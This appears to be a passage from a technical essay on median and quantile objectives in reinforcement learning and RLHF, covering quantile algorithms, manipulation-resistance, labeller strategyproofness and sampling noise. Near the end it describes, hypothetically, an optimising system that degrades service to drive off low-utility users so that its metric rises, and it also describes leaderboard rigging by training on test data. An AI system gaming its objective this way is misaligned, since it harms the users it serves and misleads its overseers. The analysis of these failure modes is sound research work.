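| Seller's rule | Median price | Mean price |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the expected price | 22 | 20.7 |
| Re-plan with the median at each offer | 22 | 20.7 |
| Refuse anything below 23 until the last offer | 23 | 17.6 |

Committing raises the median by 1, because the chance of seeing at least one offer of 23 or 24 is 53%. In the other 47% of cases, the seller has to take the last offer, which averages 11. Re-planning avoids this because the seller becomes less demanding as the offers run out. Most sellers would probably prefer re-planning here, even though it is inconsistent.

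Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured shortfalls from an approximate benchmark. A median of 22 instead of 23 in every episode would add up to a shortfall of about 83, far more than they report even for UCBVI. The benchmark was therefore probably 22, and their experiment does not show that UCB-BQRL finds the best possible median.

A month later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-vaezi and Khodadadian, 2026) replaced the planner with neural networks. In its method, Deep-BQRL, the networks take the current step, the state and the reward so far as input, and predict a fixed set of quantiles of the remaining reward. The agent takes the action with the highest buffered score. During training, the agent favours actions for which the networks' predictions differ.

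The table shows the total shortfall on the selling problem after 2,000 episodes, again averaged over three training runs. PPO and TRPO are standard policy-gradient methods that maximise the mean.

| Target | UCB-BQRL | Deep-BQRL | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantile | 28.14 | 538.33 | 583.63 | 855.22 |
| 0.9-quantile | 0.79 | 92.78 | 173.51 | 221.36 |

Deep-BQRL barely outperforms PPO at the 0.1-quantile, the target that matters most for avoiding bad outcomes. Some of Deep-BQRL's final policies also refuse low offers in the last period, when refusing means getting nothing.

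The researchers also tried FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal without slipping into a hole. A run scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the median is 1 whenever the chance of success is above a half, whether that chance is 51% or 99%. Deep-BQRL did much better than PPO and TRPO by the median, though worse than UCB-BQRL. Alipour-vaezi and Khodadadian acknowledge that choosing each action by its buffered score does not guarantee the best quantile for the whole episode, and that they cannot tell from their tests whether the method works on large problems.

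### Learning quantiles but choosing by the mean

Distributional reinforcement learning sounds as if it maximises quantiles, but it usually does not. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, study one of its main algorithms, which has contributed to systems for steering stratospheric balloons, controlling robots and discovering algorithms. For each state x, it keeps m estimates, z₁(x) to zₘ(x), of evenly spaced quantiles of the return. When the agent moves from x to x′ and receives reward r, each estimate changes by

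zᵢ(x) ← zᵢ(x) + (α/m) Σⱼ ( τᵢ − 1[ r + γzⱼ(x′) < zᵢ(x) ] )

Here α is a step size, γ is the discount factor, and τᵢ = (2i − 1)/2m is the level of the i-th quantile. The estimate rises if too few of the predicted returns are below it and falls if too many are.

This is consistent with the failure of the Bellman equation for quantiles, because the algorithm updates each estimate at the current state using all the estimates at the next state, and so passes back an approximation of the whole distribution. For a fixed policy, the whole distribution can be computed step by step, even though a single quantile cannot. Rowland and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, although some error may remain because m is finite. Difficulties arise when the agent has to choose an action by one quantile of the remaining return.

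Most distributional methods avoid that by averaging the estimates and taking the action with the highest average. This average is an estimate of the mean, and Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues note that these methods typically optimise the expected return. For the choice in the example, five estimates for the gamble would be 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3, with an average of 1.8. The certain option averages 1, so the agent gambles, as an ordinary mean maximiser would.

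Rowland and colleagues report the hypothesis that predicting a whole distribution gives a neural network more to learn from than predicting a single number. A designer can also use quantiles to make an agent cautious, but an agent that replaces the average with a low quantile at each step is in effect re-planning each time.

### When the spread is across people

All these algorithms model how a single return varies by chance. To maximise the median of people's expected returns, the system has to learn a separate expected return for each person. Under a fixed policy, each expected return satisfies its own Bellman equation, so evaluating a policy is easy. Finding the best policy is harder because the objective does not specify in advance which people must have high returns.

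For ten people, the median is at least x if some group of six each have an expected return of at least x. Once the six are chosen, finding a suitable policy is an ordinary problem with a minimum expected return for each member. But there are 210 such groups, and for 100 people there are about 10²⁹ groups of 51. There are fewer cases to consider when some people have identical prospects, and good solvers can rule out many groups without checking them. Any solution still involves choosing particular people to serve and ignoring the returns of the others.

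Gradient training makes the same selection, but less visibly. When no two people are tied, the gradient of the median across people is the gradient of one person's expected return, so only that person's rewards affect the next update. If two people near the middle swap ranks, the direction of training changes abruptly. Spreading the weight over neighbouring ranks would make the change more gradual, but people ranked below that range would still get no weight.

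A designer who instead wants the median across people within each run, averaged over runs, needs a larger state, because the best action depends on how much each person has received so far. With ten people who can each have between 0 and 20 weeks of listening, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ combinations. If the people are interchangeable, only the number of people at each total matters, which reduces this to about 30 million.

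The lower-tail mean of expected returns is much easier to optimise than the median. A mixture of two policies scores at least as high as the same weighted average of their individual scores, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. With Fan and colleagues' formula, the designer can solve for η and the policy together as a single problem. Maximin is also a single problem, because its floor applies to everyone.

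## Estimating the objective and resisting manipulation

An algorithm that optimises people's welfare works from estimates of it, such as ratings, survey answers or usage records. Some of these will be wrong or dishonest, and a common argument for the median is that bad data barely moves it. Manski and Mullahy note that health economists have occasionally suggested medians because the shape of a distribution's tails does not affect them, though the two study quantiles mainly for other reasons.

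### How many false reports it takes

Statisticians measure an estimate's resistance to false reports by its breakdown point, the smallest share of reports that someone must falsify to push the estimate as far as they like. The table gives the number of false reports needed among 100 people when there is no limit on the utility a person can claim.

| Objective | To push it down without limit | To push it up without limit |
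|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 50 | 51 |
| 0.05-quantile | 5 | 96 |
| Mean of worst-off fifth | 1 | 81 |
| Maximin | 1 | 100 |

The median has the highest breakdown point, at about half. Objectives that protect the worst off are hard to manipulate upward but easy to manipulate downward, and people who want more help have a reason to claim they are badly off.

The median's resistance to false reports is also its weakness as a measure of welfare. Among 100 people, 49 false claims of ruin cannot pull the median down to ruin, but neither can 49 true ones, because the two lists of numbers are identical. The same is true of the 0.05-quantile with four claims. No statistic calculated from the list alone can distinguish false claims from true ones.

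The median's advantage over the mean also shrinks when reports are limited to a fixed range. On a scale from 0 to 10, one false rating among 100 can move the mean by at most 0.1. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares the mean and median on AI leaderboards, where scores have a maximum and tasks take the place of people. A developer can cheat by training a model on a task's test data, which the researchers assume gives it a perfect score on that task. For each model, they calculate the smallest number of tasks on which the developer would have to cheat to rank it first. The table gives the median of that number across models.

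| How the leaderboard ranks models | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The median was harder to rig than the mean on one test and slightly easier on the other. To win on the median, a model only has to match its best rival's median on about half the tasks, so cheating on 12 of the 24 is enough, however weak the model. The median therefore protects better against a few extreme reports than against many moderate ones. The mean win rate, which averages the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, was the hardest to rig on both tests.

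### Pruning outlying reward models

Developers who try to represent disagreement in human feedback face the same choice between resisting bad data and hearing a minority. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model of RLHF with several weighted ones. For any two responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher should match the share of people who prefer it. The method needs no record of who gave which label. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the split of votes better than could any single model that always ranks one response above the other.

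Such a set may include a reward model that favours behaviour most people would strongly reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove extreme models at a limited cost in accuracy:

1. Each reward model has a disagreement score, which is the chance that it and a randomly chosen person prefer different responses.
2. A model is an outlier if its score is more than β times the lowest achievable score, plus an allowance for error in the set. The developer chooses β, which must be at least 2.
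3. Outliers can hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. The developer ranks the models by how far they depart from the set as a whole, removes the most extreme up to that share of the weight, and scales up the rest.

With β = 11, the developer removes up to 10% of the reward models' total weight, which changes the support for any response by at most 10 percentage points. But suppose 90% of people share one set of preferences, and the other 10% take the opposite side on every disputed pair. An accurate set has one reward model with 90% of the weight and another with 10%. The procedure removes the second model, so everyone appears to agree.

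The minority's model is not an outlier by the definition, because its disagreement score is only nine times the majority's. The procedure removes the model anyway, because it removes the full tenth to catch every outlier.

Halpern and colleagues designed their method to stop the majority from drowning out other views. The theorem shows that developers can drop outliers, not that they should. The disagreement score is the same whether an unusual view comes from vandals or from a small religious community. To tell them apart, developers need other evidence, such as who the labellers are and whether they give the same answers when asked again.

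### Sampling noise

Honest data are noisy too, because designers usually observe only a sample of the people affected. With a large sample of n people, the variance of each estimate is approximately

- σ²/n for the mean
- τ(1 − τ)/(n f²) for the τ-quantile
- v/(n α²) for the lower-tail mean

Here σ² is the variance of utility across people, and f is the density of utility at the α-quantile, which is high when many people's utilities are close to that quantile. The term v is the variance of people's shortfalls below the α-quantile, counting the shortfall of anyone above it as zero.

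The table applies these formulas to a sample of 10,000 people whose utilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Objective | Standard error | Sample needed to match the mean's precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| Median | 0.013 | 15,700 |
| Mean of worst-off fifth | 0.015 | 23,400 |
| 0.05-quantile | 0.021 | 44,700 |
| Mean of worst-off twentieth | 0.025 | 60,800 |

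Estimates of low quantiles are noisy because few people are near them. The density at the 0.05-quantile is about a quarter of the density at the median, and the variance formula divides by the density squared. This outweighs the effect of τ(1 − τ), which is smaller at 0.05 than at 0.5 and on its own would make the estimate more precise.

The median can also be more precise than the mean. If utilities follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails than a bell curve, the median needs only half the sample size for the same precision. Thick tails reduce precision most for the lower-tail mean, because it depends on how bad the worst cases are, and a modest sample may contain very few of them. A quantile avoids that noise because it doesn't depend on how bad those cases are.

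If a quantile is next to a gap in the distribution, its estimate can jump across the gap from one sample to another. Suppose 49% of a large population are at 0 and 51% are at 12, so the true median is 12. The median of a random sample will be 0 about 46% of the time with 100 people, 27% with 1,000 and 2% with 10,000. The population mean is 6.12, and the sample mean has a standard error of only 0.6 even with 100 people.

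Sometimes a larger sample does not improve the estimate of a quantile. In a large population with the same proportions as policy A, exactly a tenth of people are at 0, so the sample's 0.1-quantile is 0 about half the time and 12 the other half, however many people the designers survey.

Errors in measuring each person's utility bias other lower-tail objectives as well as maximin, and surveying more people does not remove the bias. Suppose everyone's true utility is 10 and the errors are the same as in the earlier maximin example. Across a large population, the mean and median of the estimates are still 10, but the 0.05-quantile is about 8.4 and the mean of the lowest twentieth is about 7.9. An objective based on the lower tail therefore favours policies whose effects are easy to measure. Observing each person for longer reduces this bias.

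### Reporting strategically

People who know how a system uses their answers may misreport to get a result they prefer. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they truly prefer by misreporting their preferences. The median has this property when a group chooses a point on a line and each member likes a point less the further it is from their ideal, a setting the economist Hervé Moulin studied in 1980.

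Suppose five people share one setting for the length of a chatbot's answers, and their ideal lengths are 100, 150, 200, 300 and 400 words. If the system uses the mean, it chooses 230 words. The person who wants 400 can get that by claiming to want 1,250. If the system uses the median, it chooses 200, and the same claim changes nothing. That person can move the median only by naming a length below 200, which makes the answers shorter. The same reasoning applies to any other fixed rank.

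Moulin's rule takes the median of people's preferred outcomes, not of their welfare. Maximising median welfare is not strategyproof, as this example with two policies shows.

| Reported utilities | Ann | Bob | Carol | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Policy Y | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Policy Y if Ann exaggerates | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

If everyone is honest, the system chooses X and Ann gets 2. If she claims that Y is worth 10 to her, it chooses Y and she gets 4.

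*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how labellers can manipulate RLHF. In its model, k labellers compare pairs of outputs, and each wants the trained policy to serve their own reward. The developer wants to maximise the labellers' mean welfare. The paper shows that labellers can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that maximises a cautious estimate of mean welfare.

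A single labeller who misreports their preferences can ruin the second method. In the paper's example, this labeller gets nothing from option a and a tiny benefit from option b, while everyone else benefits from a and gets nothing from b. Option b also has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. By pretending to care intensely about that feature, the labeller gets the system to choose b, and almost all of the possible welfare is lost.

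The manipulation in the example works because the labeller can claim a preference k − 1 times as strong as anyone else's real one. Scaling everyone's preferences to the same strength would prevent this, but it would also hide how much a real minority has at stake.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible mean welfare. Their proof relies on a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. Under this theorem, a rule that has to work for every possible set of preferences can be strategyproof only if it always follows one fixed person or always chooses between the same two outcomes. If the rule may use chance, it can also draw at random among rules of these kinds.

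For example, suppose a system always follows one labeller out of 100. That labeller values option a at 1 and option b at 0.99, while the other 99 value a at 0 and b at 1. The system chooses a, which has a mean value of 0.01, although b has a mean value of almost 1.

The theorem may not apply if people's preferences have a simpler structure. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a system that must settle many questions, each with two possible answers, and assume that each person's utility adds up across questions. Holding a separate vote on each question is then strategyproof, because the vote uses only the direction of each person's preference, so exaggerating has no effect. But under majority voting, a majority with little at stake can again outvote a minority with a lot at stake.

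Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate:

1. From each labeller's comparisons, estimate how much weight they put on each feature of an output, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights.
3. Score each policy by the lowest welfare that any weights within the margins of error would give it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

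They prove that it is approximately strategyproof if three conditions hold. Rewards must be linear in known features, the system must be able to raise or lower each feature independently, and each labeller's comparisons must cover the possible policies well. The second condition lets the system decide separately whether to have more or less of each feature, much as in Moulin's setting. Estimation errors can still give a labeller a small incentive to misreport, but the maximum gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeller.

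The paper also bounds how far the chosen policy's mean welfare falls short of the best possible. With d features, k labellers and n comparisons per labeller, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is √(d/k) plus k√(d/n), with the second term multiplied by a measure of how well the data cover the best policy. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

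The first term covers the gap between the median weight and the mean weight. Adding labellers can shrink it only if the median and mean are equal in the population, as they are under the symmetric tastes that the sign estimator relies on. The paper states the bound without this condition, but the bound fails in the earlier 70/30 example, where the weights on a single feature are 1 and −10. The median there is close to 1 and the mean close to −2.3 however many labellers there are, so the method raises the feature and mean welfare falls.

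Although the method uses medians, its objective is mean welfare, not a quantile. It takes medians of labellers' weights on features, not of their welfare. In the next example, each of three features can range from −1 to 1, and a labeller's welfare is the sum of the features, each multiplied by the labeller's weight on it.

| Labeller | Weights on the three features | Welfare with every feature at 1 | Welfare with every feature at −1 |
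|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second | −1, 1, −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Third | −1, −1, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Fourth and fifth | 1, 1, 1 | 3 each | −3 each |

The median weight on every feature is 1, so with accurate estimates the method sets every feature to 1. Mean welfare is then 0.6, but median welfare is −1. Setting every feature to −1 would give a mean of −0.6 and a median of 1, so it would be the better choice under a median objective.

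### Changing who is counted

Even if every report is accurate, an optimiser can raise its score by changing who is in the population.

Suppose a service has five users with utilities of 1, 6, 7, 8 and 8, for a mean of 6. The system makes the service so bad for the first user that they leave, and the change also lowers each other user's utility by half a point. The remaining users have utilities of 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 7.5, so the mean rises to 6.75 although nobody is better off.

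Suppose five users have utilities of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 9, so the median is 5. If the two users with the lowest utilities leave, the median rises to 9. Signing up two new users with utilities of 9 has the same effect, even if nothing changes for the original five.

A system that maximizes the mean gains most by losing its worst-off users. Under the median, losing any user below the middle helps equally, so the system has an incentive to drive out whichever of them are easiest to lose. Maximin is even more vulnerable to this manipulation, because the score rises as soon as the single worst-off user leaves. In the second example, that departure raises the minimum from 2 to 3 but leaves the median at 5.

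The Texas teachers changed the population in this way when they referred weak pupils for special education to keep those pupils' scores out of the school's rating. A learning system could do the same without any plan to exclude people, if its designers calculate the score only from people who still use the system.

Designers can counter this by fixing the list of people in advance and assigning a utility to anyone who leaves. If leaving counts as 0, the mean in the first example falls from 6 to 5.4, so the system no longer gains by driving the user away. In the second example, the median stays at 5 when the two users leave, so the system has no incentive either to drive them away or to keep them.

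Zero is not always the right value for a user who leaves, because they may have switched to a better service and be doing well, or they may have followed bad medical advice and be far worse off than before.
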